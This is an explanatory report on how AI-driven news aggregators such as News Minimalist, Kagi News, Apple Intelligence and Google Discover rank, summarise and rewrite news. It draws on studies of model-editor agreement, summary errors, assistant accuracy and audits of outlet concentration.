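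| May 2023 | GPT-4 | about 1,000 | Scale, magnitude, potential, credibility |
| January 2025 | ChatGPT | about 20,000 | Seven, including novelty |
| May 2025 | ChatGPT | about 30,000 | Not listed |
| May 2026 | Gemini (Google) | about 30,000 | Seven, listed below |

In the version that News Minimalist described in May 2026, a large model first rates thousands of past stories on seven factors: scale (how broadly the event affects humanity), impact (how strong the immediate effect is), novelty, potential (how likely it is to shape the future), legacy (how likely people are to see it as a turning point), positivity, and the credibility of the source. Software combines the ratings into a significance score from 0 to 10. Yakhin then trains a smaller, cheaper model to reproduce those scores and uses it to score each day's articles. Readers therefore see the small model's estimates of the scores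 the large model would produce, and the description includes no figure for how closely the two match.

Potential was one of the earliest factors. In a January 2025 post, yakhinvadim explained it by comparing two deaths. One 80-year-old dies of cancer, and another dies of a new virus called COVID. The immediate harm is the same, but the second death may be the start of a pandemic.

Most articles score low. A bus crash near Berlin that killed two people got 1.8. An article about leaked Google documents got 3.9, which put it in the top 14% of that day's 28,286 articles, according to News Minimalist's *Google Search leak reveals insights into ranking algorithm*. The free feed includes only stories above 5.5, or about ten a week out of some 200,000 articles.

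### What the choice of average does

Yakhin's 2026 description doesn't explain how the software combines the seven ratings. An earlier one gave the method as a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the ratings together, each raised to the power of its weight:

score = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

The weights add up to 1. One very low rating lowers a geometric mean much more than an ordinary average. With four equally weighted factors rated 8, 8, 8 and 1, the score is (8 × 8 × 8 × 1)^¼, or about 4.8, while the ordinary average is 6.25. A single rating of 0 makes the score 0.

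A geometric mean suits a factor like credibility. The earliest version had no such factor and gave top scores to tabloid articles claiming the world was ending. If the 1 in the example is a tabloid's credibility and the cut-off is 5.5, the article gets in with an ordinary average but not with a geometric mean.

A very low credibility rating can also push a sound article far down the ranking. In May 2023 a reader noticed a serious piece about regenerative medicine near the very bottom. The model had given its content 2.8, but a credibility rating of 1 out of 10 had reduced the final score to 0.3. Yakhin first suspected that the model had misclassified the source as a tabloid, then remembered that he had instructed it to give every unknown source a 1. The same thing might well have happened to the farming newspaper.

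Positivity has a weight of only 1/20, but it can still determine which stories readers see. Suppose a war and a medical discovery both get 6 on the other six factors, while the war gets 1 for positivity and the discovery gets 9. Under a geometric mean, the war scores 5.49 and the discovery 6.12, so only the discovery gets into the free feed. Yakhin includes positivity because he thinks news outlets report too much bad news, and he wants to restore a 50:50 ratio of good to bad, though nobody has shown that half of the world's significant events are good. He says that without positivity, stories scoring above 5 are mostly wars and natural disasters.

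### Is significance objective?

Yakhin distinguishes significance from importance. He argues that importance is personal, since news about a relative's health matters to him but not to the world. He says significance "is objective" because it concerns how much an event affects humanity as a whole.

A reader in the January 2025 discussion objected that people recognise significance only in hindsight, and doubted that the US debt ceiling or the war in Ukraine would matter much on a human scale. Yakhin agreed that "true" significance shows only later, but said he aimed to get 90% of the way there by finding events likely to affect large groups of people or major systems. He wrote that language models always make mistakes but could work well as a first filter.

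That is a fair defence of the product, but it leaves little of the claim to objectivity. The 90% is also an ambition, since nobody has measured it. Yakhin could start to measure it by asking historians which of the events scored since 2023 still look significant.

Even with perfect foresight, someone would still have to choose the weights used to rank events. Here are two invented events, each with four ratings combined by geometric mean.

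| Event | Scale | Impact | Novelty | Potential | Equal weights | Impact counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 5 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Wheat fungus | 8 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 5.6 | 4.6 |

People who think that deaths today should outweigh possible deaths later will prefer the last column, and no fact about the two events can prove them wrong. Yakhin makes that choice for everyone who uses the service. Potential and legacy both concern the future, so his current list of factors may already count long-term effects twice. Positivity and credibility do not measure an event's effect on humanity.

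Hindsight may also affect the scores. In the same discussion, Yakhin said he did not fully trust ChatGPT to rate historic events because it had already learned that they were significant. Yet the current method begins with a large model rating past stories. If that model's training data include how those stories ended, the small model learns from ratings based on information that isn't yet available for today's news.

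The amount of coverage also still affects the ranking, which Yakhin wanted to avoid. He acknowledges that a topic with many articles is more likely to reach the top, because the articles describe events differently and some versions score higher. Suppose two events both deserve a 5, and the model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.5. If seven articles cover the first event and 410 cover the second, the highest score will average about 5.7 for the first and 6.5 for the second. An aggregator can avoid this by averaging the scores within each cluster.

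Opinions vary on how different the result looks from an ordinary front page. Yakhin's best example of a difference is a proposed fight between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, which topped most feeds ranked by votes or coverage but did not make his top 50. One reader found the selection much like the headlines of two or three leading newspapers. Both may be right, since serious newspapers seldom lead with such stories either.

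### How Kagi News picks its stories

Kagi News is also meant to give busy people only what matters, but Kagi reveals less about how it chooses stories. Kagi says its daily digest covers everything important in five minutes. Readers can choose categories, set the number of stories and hide topics, but they cannot make the summaries favour particular outlets. In *I want to be able to opt out of AI slop news*, a thread on Kagi's feedback forum, someone who appears to be a staff member says that allowing this would defeat the purpose of breaking echo chambers.

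None of this explains how the software gets from thousands of articles to a handful of stories. Kagi's help page promises news based on "relevance, not revenue" and credits open-source software with "ensuring transparency in news selection". But the listed contents of its public repository, *kite-public*, are the web app, the feeds and information about media organisations, with no code for selecting stories. The software may look for events reported by several outlets, which would fit the rule that a category needs 25 feeds, but this is a guess.

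In a July 2025 Hacker News discussion of the test version of Kagi's news service, one European complained that half of the "World" page was about Donald Trump, and another counted eight American stories out of ten. A third suggested that Kagi explain how it selects reports.

Sorting stories into categories also lets Kagi avoid the hardest comparisons. In *Single most important news story of the day*, a user asks for a ranking across categories, because a Russian attack on Europe would matter more than a new species found in the deep ocean. Most people would agree with that example, but a ranking would also have to compare the bank's hidden losses with the wheat fungus, and people might disagree about which matters more.

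### Testing models against journalists

Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, tested whether models could find leads for a reporter who covers the use of AI in newsrooms. Three of the researchers extracted 75 "use cases", or ways a newsroom was using generative AI, from 20 articles and rated the newsworthiness of each from 1 to 5. Five OpenAI models then did the same. Their instructions listed relevance to current issues, impact on many people, potential for controversy and, with double weight, whether a general audience could understand the item.

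The people hardly agreed with one another. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two editors give the same rating 40% of the time, and chance alone would produce 25% agreement, kappa is 0.15 ÷ 0.75, or 0.2. The researchers' own kappa values ranged from 0.034 to 0.290. The researchers compared the models with the average of the three human ratings.

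| Model | Items rated | Exact match | Within one point | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 65 | 46.2% | 92.3% | 0.46 |
| o3 | 72 | 44.4% | 86.1% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 60 | 36.7% | 80.0% | 0.48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67 | 16.4% | 71.6% | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 49 | 14.3% | 75.5% | 0.23 |

"Within one point" is an easy target on a five-point scale. The study's error figures imply that the human averages had a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Anyone who gave every item the same middling rating would therefore have landed within a point of most of them. In fact, that constant guess would have had a smaller typical error than any of the five models. (This is the meaning of the negative R² values that the researchers report, since R² is 0 for such a guess.)

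A constant guess can't rank stories, however, and the correlations show that the models could rank them to some extent. Much of their error came from scoring everything too high, which matters for a fixed cut-off such as 5.5 but would not change the order of stories on a page.

The models were much better at finding the use cases than at rating them. The best, o3, found 72 of the 75 and added seven that the researchers had not listed, so the researchers chose it for a one-week field test. It read 89 articles and extracted 274 use cases. One of the researchers, who reports on the subject, checked a random 20.

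The average ratings were close, at 3.27 for o3 and 3.47 for the reporter, but their ratings of individual items matched exactly only 26.7% of the time and came within one point 46.7% of the time. These figures are consistent with a sample of 15 items, which would mean four exact matches and seven ratings within one point. When the researchers counted a rating of 4 or more as high, precision and recall were both 0.50, meaning that the reporter agreed with half of o3's high ratings and o3 missed half of the reporter's. Choosing at random would have done about as well if the reporter rated about half of the items highly, which an average of 3.47 makes plausible.

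When the model and the reporter disagreed, the model tended to overrate vague but novel ideas, such as "AI-driven investigative tools", and underrate tools that were already making a difference in a newsroom. Four of the 20 items were duplicates, because the software treated each article separately. Still, three of the items that both rated highly were new to the reporter, and a typical daily run cost about 15 cents. The list may be worthwhile for a reporter who can spend ten minutes checking it, but it is less useful to a service that publishes it unchecked.

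### The European broadcasters' test

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, runs a news exchange that takes in about 2,000 stories a day. Mel and Noir (2025), in *Public Service Algorithm*, used 30 articles from the exchange, translated into English, to compare eight models with a panel of editors. They recruited 30 editors, and 27 took part. Some rated nearly all the articles and others only a few.

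The editors and models gave every article up to five points on each of four criteria. One criterion, in-depth analysis, was worth a point each for verifiable facts, essential details, an expert voice, at least two named sources, and broader insights. The others were diversity (voices from under-reported communities), relevance across borders, and a forward-looking approach to shared problems. A checklist like this is easier to apply than a question about significance, but it measures something else, so a one-line report that a war has begun would score almost nothing for depth.

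To check the reliability of the editors' average score, the researchers calculated an intraclass correlation, ICC(2,k). It estimates how much of the variation in that average reflects real differences between articles rather than differences between editors and random error. A large panel can have a high ICC even if its members disagree, because averaging partly cancels out their differences. The last column estimates the ICC for a single editor, assuming the calculation included ten editors.

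| Criterion | Panel's average | One editor (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Relevance across borders | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Diversity | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Forward-looking | 0.75 | 0.23 |

Some of the disagreement arose because some editors scored more strictly than others. One editor's average scores ran from 0.18 for diversity to 1.89 for depth, while another averaged above 3 on most criteria. The broadcasters plan to let editors select articles by setting cut-off scores. With a cut-off of 3, the second editor would accept a large part of the exchange and the first very little.

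The researchers then compared each model's five highest-scoring articles with the panel's. Precision@5 is the share of the model's five that are also in the panel's five. NDCG@5 gives credit for the panel's score of each chosen article, with less credit further down the list:

DCG = the sum, over positions i, of the panel's score ÷ log₂(i + 1)

NDCG is the model's total divided by the total for the best possible list. Suppose a list has three places and the panel's best articles score 4, 3 and 2. The ideal total is 4 + 3 ÷ 1.585 + 2 ÷ 2, or 6.89. A model that swaps the first two and puts an article scoring 1 in third place gets 6.02, so its NDCG is 0.87. Even a poor list can have an NDCG well above zero, and three articles that all score 1 would get 0.31.

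| Model | NDCG@5 | Panel's top five found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | 0.95 | 4 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.94 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.91 | 3 |
| Command R+ | 0.82 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 3 |
| WizardLM 2 | 0.66 | 2 |
| Mistral Large | 0.51 | 2 |

(Mel and Noir give the best two models a Precision@5 of 0.75, which is impossible with five articles. Their lists show four matches, or 0.8.)

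Five articles picked at random from the 30 would include at least four of the panel's favourites less than once in a thousand tries, so the best two models clearly detected something the editors valued. A random pick would include at least two favourites about 18% of the time, so the lowest scores could be luck. The small Mistral Nemo did far better than the larger Mistral Large, which suggests that an aggregator should test a model on its own task before paying for a larger one.

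Six of the eight models put the same article in their top five, although the panel of editors had not. The models may not have been wrong, since the article could have been the editors' sixth choice. But their agreement is a reason not to treat several models as independent judges, as is the finding that models' ratings of outlets resemble each other more than they resemble experts' ratings.

### What disagreement among editors does to the figures

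When people disagree about the right answer, even an ideal model cannot get a high score. Suppose the reliability of one editor's rating is 0.2, in line with the kappas that Hagar and colleagues found. The average of three such editors has a reliability of 3 × 0.2 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.2), or 0.43. A model that perfectly captured what the editors have in common could reach a correlation of only √0.43, or about 0.65, with that average. Compared with that limit, o3's 0.52 looks respectable. The limit is a rough estimate and may be too low, because kappa can treat a near miss as complete disagreement.

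A model can also match the editors' average rating without agreeing with any of them. If three editors rate a story 1, 4 and 4, the average is 3, so a model that answers 3 gets a perfect score for a rating none of them gave. A fairer benchmark is how often one editor agrees with the average of the others. A model that agrees as often is about as good as another editor.

People often disagree when they judge news. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists results from earlier studies, including a kappa of 0.21 for agreement both on how strongly a headline works as clickbait and on whether a sentence is biased. In a survey of 5,035 adults, respondents did barely better than chance at telling factual statements from opinions.

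Part of the disagreement is a difference in editorial taste. *NewsHomepages* (2025) trained models on the homepage layouts of seven outlets, since editors give the best positions to the stories they consider most newsworthy. It then had each model rank the same policies from San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. The paper concluded that layouts reveal priorities beyond a preference for certain topics, though many of the models performed poorly. An aggregator that trains a model on one newspaper's choices will reproduce that newspaper's taste.

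The newsroom and broadcasters' studies used models from 2024 and 2025. The best models of late 2026 would probably follow a checklist more reliably, but using them would not make the editors agree with each other.

### Does the score depend on wording, order or country?

A model can give the same article different scores on different tries. In 2023 Yakhin used the setting meant to make a model's answers as repeatable as possible, but when he rescored articles that had puzzled him, he sometimes got a completely different number. This matters near a cut-off. An article whose scores average 5.4, with a standard deviation of 0.3, will pass a cut-off of 5.5 about 37% of the time. Averaging nine scores reduces that to 16% but costs nine times as much.

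Averaging repeated ratings does not remove a bias that affects all of them. For instance, if a model rates a list of articles together, an article's score may depend on its neighbours or its position in the list. Yakhin avoids this by having the model score each article alone, without examples. This also makes it easier to compare articles from different months, but it gives the model nothing to compare an article with. One reader who had tried a similar project got better ratings by giving the model all the options at once. A service that rates articles together can shuffle the list and check whether the ranking changes.

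Bias towards particular countries is harder to remove. In 2023 readers complained that News Minimalist was full of American news, although the model already had instructions to judge from the viewpoint of humanity as a whole. Yakhin thought this might be because he collected only English-language articles, and he later added other languages. Nine of the site's 12 languages are European. News Minimalist calls the 12 the most widely spoken, but they include Greek and Swedish and leave out Portuguese, Bengali and Japanese. In January 2025 Yakhin said the feed was still very US-heavy because outlets everywhere were writing about Trump.

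Telling a model to be fair may do little to reduce its bias. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with 109 historical events on which American, British, Soviet and Chinese accounts differ. The models tended to favour the American account. Instructions to be fair had little or no effect, while telling a model to answer as a Chinese patriot, for example, greatly increased the bias. The test measured which country's account a model favours, so it is only indirect evidence about importance scores. It does suggest that a few words in the instructions can increase a model's bias more easily than reduce it.

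Models may also know less about places that journalists neglect. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) cites a 2007 finding by Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg that a disaster in Africa had to kill far more people than one in Eastern Europe to get similar coverage on American television. The 2026 study found that models reasoned worse about conflicts in under-covered countries. Giving them counts of recent violent events made the results for those countries even worse, and GPT-4o did far worse than a simple statistical formula. If models have similar trouble judging importance, they might score the wheat fungus lower in Chad than in France, even with the same facts in the article.

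An aggregator could test whether the country affects a model's score by taking a report of a flood that killed 200 people, changing only the country and comparing the scores. If the flood gets 6 in Portugal and 4 in Mozambique, the number of deaths cannot explain the difference. The test works less well for a bank failure, which affects more people in the United States than in Malta. The altered article must also remain believable. In the geopolitical study, the models often rejected both accounts when the countries' names were swapped, perhaps because the swap confused them.

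## Errors added by machine-written headlines and summaries

A language model that misjudges an article's importance puts it in the wrong place but leaves the text alone. At the last stage, display, many aggregators now replace the publisher's headline or opening lines with a model's own wording. This can add errors that no publisher made, so a careful choice of outlets doesn't prevent them. (False source articles are a separate problem, because even a perfect summary would repeat their claims.)

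### Summarising one article or merging several

News Minimalist bases each summary on one article. In the January 2025 discussion, yakhinvadim explained that readers can then trace every statement to a single source and said, without giving figures, that this made invented details "extremely rare".

Kagi News merges several articles into one page, which can include quotes, differing perspectives, a timeline and historical background. To merge articles, a model has to collect their claims, drop the repeats, choose between versions that conflict and join what is left into fluent sentences. Suppose an aggregator has these three invented reports in one cluster:

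- The farming newspaper reports that inspectors have found a new strain of wheat rust in two districts.
- A broadcaster reports that, according to a farmers' union, the ministry ignored warnings for a year. The ministry denies it.
- A news agency reports that an older strain has destroyed a third of the harvest in a neighbouring country. The clustering software has put this article in the wrong story.

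The model writes: "A new strain of wheat rust has destroyed a third of the harvest in two districts, after the ministry ignored warnings for a year."

The model has cut "according to a farmers' union" to save space, and has also cut the denial, which seems out of place without the accusation's source. A disputed claim now reads as settled. The model has also confused two outbreaks, placing the harvest loss in the wrong country. Every detail still comes from one of the articles, so software that only checks whether each number and name appears in the sources would find no error. Links to the three articles would make the summary look well supported, although none of them supports the whole sentence.

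Summaries that merge several articles also take longer to check. Checking eight claims against one article takes eight comparisons, but checking them against ten articles could take 80.

One advantage of merging articles is that it can reveal an error in one of them. If the farming newspaper mistakenly reports twelve districts and two other outlets say there were only two, a merged summary can mention the disagreement, while a summary of the newspaper's article alone would repeat the mistake. The comparison helps only if the other outlets did their own reporting, since copies of one report would all contain the same error.

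Even a summary of a single source can be wrong. In the best-known failures, the software seems to have introduced the error while shortening one headline or article.

### Apple's false alerts under publishers' names

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, includes notification summaries that condense several alerts from one app into a line or two. On 21 November 2024, a summary of New York Times alerts reportedly included the words "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had actually reported that the International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister. BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* notes that the BBC could not independently verify a screenshot of the summary.

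The next month, within days of the feature's launch in Britain, some iPhone users saw an alert under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". American police had arrested Mangione over the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, but he had not shot himself. The alert correctly summarised two other stories, about Syria and South Korea.

Two more false alerts followed on 3 January 2025, according to MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025). One said that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship before the final had started. Littler did win that evening, so anyone who checked the result the next day would not have noticed the error. The other said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, but the original story was about a Brazilian player.

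The BBC complained to Apple in December. Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make clear which summaries AI had written. Critics thought this was too little, and in mid-January Apple suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps. BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* quotes the campaign group Reporters Without Borders, which wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, a standard that no human editor meets either.

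Apple brought news summaries back in July 2025, in a test version of iOS 26. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that users could now choose whether to turn them on. The summaries appeared in italics with the notice "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". Apple said it had improved them, and it kept the feature in the finished version that autumn.

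The label tells readers whose words they are reading, but it does not make the words more accurate. The non-profit AI Forensics found subtler faults when it tested the model on Apple's devices (*On-Device Foundational Biases*, 2026). In summaries of 200 generated news stories, the model mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the person was white, 64% when the person was Black, and over 80% when the person was Hispanic or Asian. Each summary could be accurate, so fact-checking them one at a time would miss the pattern.

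The researchers also wrote 70,000 texts in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers, as in "The surgeon spoke to the nurse because she was late". The model picked one of the workers in 77% of its summaries, and 67% of those choices matched gender stereotypes. It therefore added a stereotype in about half of its summaries (0.77 × 0.67 = 0.52). The texts were ambiguous on purpose, so the rate in ordinary news is probably much lower.

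### Google Discover's rewritten headlines

In early December 2025, The Verge reported that Google Discover was replacing some publishers' headlines with AI-written ones. The examples below come from The Decoder, Android Authority and CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026).

| What the publisher reported | Discover's headline | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Valve's new games machine looks like a console but won't have a console's price | "Steam Machine price revealed" | Valve had not revealed a price |
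| One AMD graphics card outsold Nvidia's whole new range at one German retailer | "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" | One shop's sales became a general result |
| Players of the game Baldur's Gate 3 found a trick for building an army of unkillable children | "BG3 players exploit children" | The children no longer appear to be fictional |
| Buyers who hope for faster charging should get the "slower" Qi2 charger | "Qi2 slows down older Pixels" | Shopping advice became a claim about a fault |
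| The opposite of Discover's headline | "US reverses foreign drone ban" | The meaning flipped |

Most of these headlines leave out the words that limited the claim. An aggregator that allows only four or five words for a headline makes such errors more likely, however good its model is.

Google first called the headlines a small test meant to help people grasp articles faster. *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI* (Hollister, 2026) reports that by late January it was calling them a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction". User satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy, because someone who reads "Steam Machine price revealed" and scrolls on without opening the article won't see the mistake and has no reason to be dissatisfied.

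Google also says the wording is a title for a trending topic, not for a particular article. But CJR notes that it looks like a headline and often links to only one story. A reader would naturally assume it describes that story, and blame the outlet if the wording is wrong.

In March 2026 The Verge found that Google was rewriting headlines in ordinary search results as well. "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible" had become "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Google called this a small experiment and said it had no plans to introduce the feature widely, but would run similar experiments in future.

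### How often AI assistants get the news wrong

Apple and Google have not published error rates for these features, so a handful of bad examples cannot show how common the mistakes are. The largest systematic study covers a related task, answering questions about the news. For EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, examined 2,709 answers from the free versions of four AI assistants. (The EBU is the European Broadcasting Union, whose test of importance ratings came up earlier.)

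Each broadcaster asked the assistants the same 30 questions in late May and early June 2025, and told them to use its journalism where possible. Its journalists then judged the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and "editorialization", meaning opinions the assistant added to the broadcaster's reporting.

| Assistant | Answers with a significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
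|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Sourcing problems included missing sources and links to pages that did not support the answer. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers and context in 14%. If minor problems are counted, 81% of answers had something wrong. Gemini considerably raised the share of answers with a significant problem, which would have been about 34% without it.

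The 45% is the share of answers with at least one serious fault, not the share of statements that are faulty. If each answer makes ten statements, and each statement has a 6% chance of a serious fault, about 46% of answers will contain at least one (1 − 0.94¹⁰). A short summary therefore has fewer statements that could be wrong, but also less room for context.

One Gemini answer combined several of these faults. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio segment as evidence. It altered a quotation from the programme, and its link led to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph that contained none of the information. It attributed another claim to Wikipedia, which had attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article.

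An earlier BBC study found that AI answers attributed opinions to the broadcaster that it had never expressed. According to Digital Content Next (2025), Perplexity described Iran's actions as "restrained" and Israel's as "aggressive" in an answer based on a BBC article, but the article used neither description.

The assistants did worst on front-page news. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Death tolls change by the hour, and an assistant may find an old article. yakhinvadim had the same problem when he tried publishing his newsletter weekly. He said articles were often "not just old, but plain wrong" by the end of the week, so he switched to an issue every two or three days.

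The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since they want regulators to act and AI companies to give their journalism more prominence. The journalists also decided what counted as significant. Asking an assistant to use one broadcaster's journalism may have caused some of the sourcing faults, because the best source was sometimes elsewhere. But these objections would not explain a false quotation or a link to an unrelated video.

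The assistants were already improving in 2025. Among answers the BBC assessed, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in its first study to 37% in the second. The share of questions the assistants refused also fell, from 3% to 0.5%, so they were answering more of the difficult ones.

No repeat of the study seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The EBU (2025) said it wanted to find a way to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it was still using the 2025 figures at an event in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The best models are now much stronger than those the broadcasters tested, so the 45% figure is probably out of date.

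Two smaller, more recent tests measured different things. CJR reports that in April 2026 the New York Times found that one in ten answers in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, was incorrect. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had actually shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. That is encouraging, but a chatbot that spots a false premise can still leave an attribution, such as "according to a farmers' union", out of a summary.

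### Who gets the blame

The BBC's complaint to Apple was mainly about its reputation, because the false alert carried its name. Survey evidence suggests it was right to worry. In separate BBC research cited in the foreword to the EBU and BBC study, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. People held both the AI company and the news brand responsible.

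Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, based on an online survey of 2,000 people in the UK, reports a similar attitude to AI in the media generally. 63% of respondents looked to government and independent regulators to govern its use, but people still held media brands directly responsible.

These are answers to survey questions, and people may react differently to a real mistake. Nobody appears to have measured how much trust the BBC lost over the Mangione alert, if it lost any.

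The publisher's name also makes people more likely to believe the summary. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for the publishers' association AOP. More than 90% of people who completely trusted the source cited in an AI answer trusted the answer, compared with about 25% of those who neither trusted nor distrusted the source and about 10% of those who completely distrusted the source. Publishers have an interest in this finding, and the survey recorded opinions instead of testing people's reactions to real answers. Still, the result fits the NewsLens experiments, in which an outlet's name strongly affected how readers rated its articles.

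An aggregator can therefore gain credibility from a respected outlet's name while the outlet takes part of the blame for the aggregator's mistakes. This weakens the aggregator's incentive to check its summaries. The problem is worse when the aggregator names the wrong outlet. A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with their study lists misattributing syndicated material as a separate error. If a newspaper prints a news agency's report and a model garbles it, the newspaper may take the blame for a story its reporters never wrote.

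Citations are supposed to solve this by letting readers check the original, but few people do. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Clicking looks even rarer when it is measured rather than self-reported. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on a link inside Google's AI summary in just 1% of visits to a results page that had one. At that rate, only about one in 100 people who see a faulty summary could notice the error by checking a source. Some of those who click will land on a page that does not contain the claim at all, as Radio France did.

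Even when a publisher spots the mistake, it cannot edit the aggregator's text. It can correct its own article, but the summary changes only when the aggregator's software reads the article again. Kagi refreshes its news once a day, at around noon UTC, so if a newspaper corrects an article at 1 p.m. UTC, Kagi's readers might not see the correction for 23 hours. The BBC complained directly to Apple, which switched the summaries off about a month later.

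## What audits find about outlets, subjects and political balance

A single front page isn't enough to judge how an aggregator selects news, so researchers record what it shows hundreds or thousands of times and look for patterns. These studies, called audits, mostly find that a few large national outlets get much of the space. American aggregators also tend to show more left-leaning outlets than right-leaning ones, but whether that amounts to bias depends on what the selection is compared with.

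### How outsiders study a closed system

Auditors rarely see a company's code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) notes that most of them study what an algorithm displays, which reveals its effects but little about how it works.

The simplest audit method is repeated scraping, in which software opens an app or page at regular intervals and saves the headlines. This produces a long, unbroken record, but only of what one reader would see.

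To find out whether readers see different things, researchers can create scripted accounts that differ in one respect, such as location, but these accounts may not behave like people. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) argues that its results cannot be generalised without a comparison with real users. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), researchers spent about nine person-months trying to repeat earlier studies that used scripted accounts, and found that small changes to the simulated user's interests or to the way they measured the outcome could alter the findings.

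Screenshots from volunteers or paid helpers show what real people see, but differences in timing can make them misleading. For *Getting to the Core of Algorithmic News Aggregators*, Jack Bandy and Nicholas Diakopoulos of Northwestern University paid people to take screenshots of Apple News's Trending Stories at the same minute. In one test, only seven of ten screenshots matched, and two people in the same postcode saw different headlines. The researchers took this as a sign of personalisation, but warned that some phones might have been slow to update.

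For their next study, they added a simulated iPhone with no user history as a control. Of 83 correctly timed screenshots, 74 matched the simulated phone's list and nine differed by one headline. All nine headlines had been on the simulated phone's previous list, so delay explained every difference.

### Apple News in 2019

*Auditing News Curation Systems* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2019) compared the Top Stories chosen by Apple's editors with the Trending Stories chosen by an algorithm. The researchers moved a simulated phone through all 50 state capitals and found that its location made no difference to Trending Stories, so one simulated phone was enough for the main study, which ran for 62 days from 9 March to 9 May 2019.

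| | Top Stories (editors) | Trending Stories (algorithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1,268 | 3,144 |
| Different outlets | 87 | 83 |
| Most common outlet | Washington Post, 9.8% | CNN, 16.1% |
| Share of the top three outlets | 23.7% | 45.2% |
| Share of the top ten outlets | 55.7% | 74.8% |
| Evenness | 0.780 | 0.689 |
| Average time on display | 7.2 hours | 2.9 hours |

The evenness score is 1 if every outlet supplies the same number of articles, and approaches 0 if one outlet supplies nearly all of them:

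evenness = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ) ÷ ln n

Here n is the number of outlets and each p is one outlet's share. The score is 1 when four outlets have 25% each. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the score is 0.94 ÷ 1.39, or 0.68.

The two sections also covered different subjects. Typical phrases in Trending headlines included "found dead", "florida man" and the names of celebrities such as Kate Middleton and Justin Bieber. Those in Top Stories included "affordable care act", "border wall" and "brexit deal". Journalists call the first kind of story soft news and the second hard news.

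Apple's editors drew on outlets more evenly than its algorithm did, and chose more news about policy. But this comparison covers only one algorithm, which presumably favored popular articles because it filled a section called "Trending". An algorithm that scored articles for significance might have chosen as much hard news as the editors.

The figures also date from spring 2019. The New York Times, then the fourth most common outlet in Top Stories, left Apple News in 2020.

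### Which outlets Google favours

Google's selection is concentrated too. In *Search as News Curator*, Trielli and Diakopoulos (2019) studied the Top Stories box that appears among ordinary search results. For a month in late 2017, their software searched for terms connected with the day's hard news, repeating each search every minute for 24 hours and recording the three articles in the box. They counted each appearance of an article as one impression.

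Twenty of the 678 outlets received 52% of the impressions. CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post together received 23%. Concentration varied widely by subject. Searches for Rex Tillerson, then the US secretary of state, returned 38 outlets, but the New York Times and CNN received 75% of the impressions. A search for Sammamish, a small city in Washington state, returned three local outlets, each with a third of the impressions.

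The box also strongly favoured recent articles, and 83.5% of impressions went to those less than a day old. A month-old investigation of the wheat fungus would have had little chance of appearing if many outlets were covering the subject, although older articles did sometimes appear on subjects few outlets had covered.

Google News recommendations were similarly concentrated in 2016, when five outlets supplied 49% of those in Nechushtai and Lewis's study of filter bubbles. Showing everyone similar stories avoids filter bubbles, but it also sends readers to the same few publishers.

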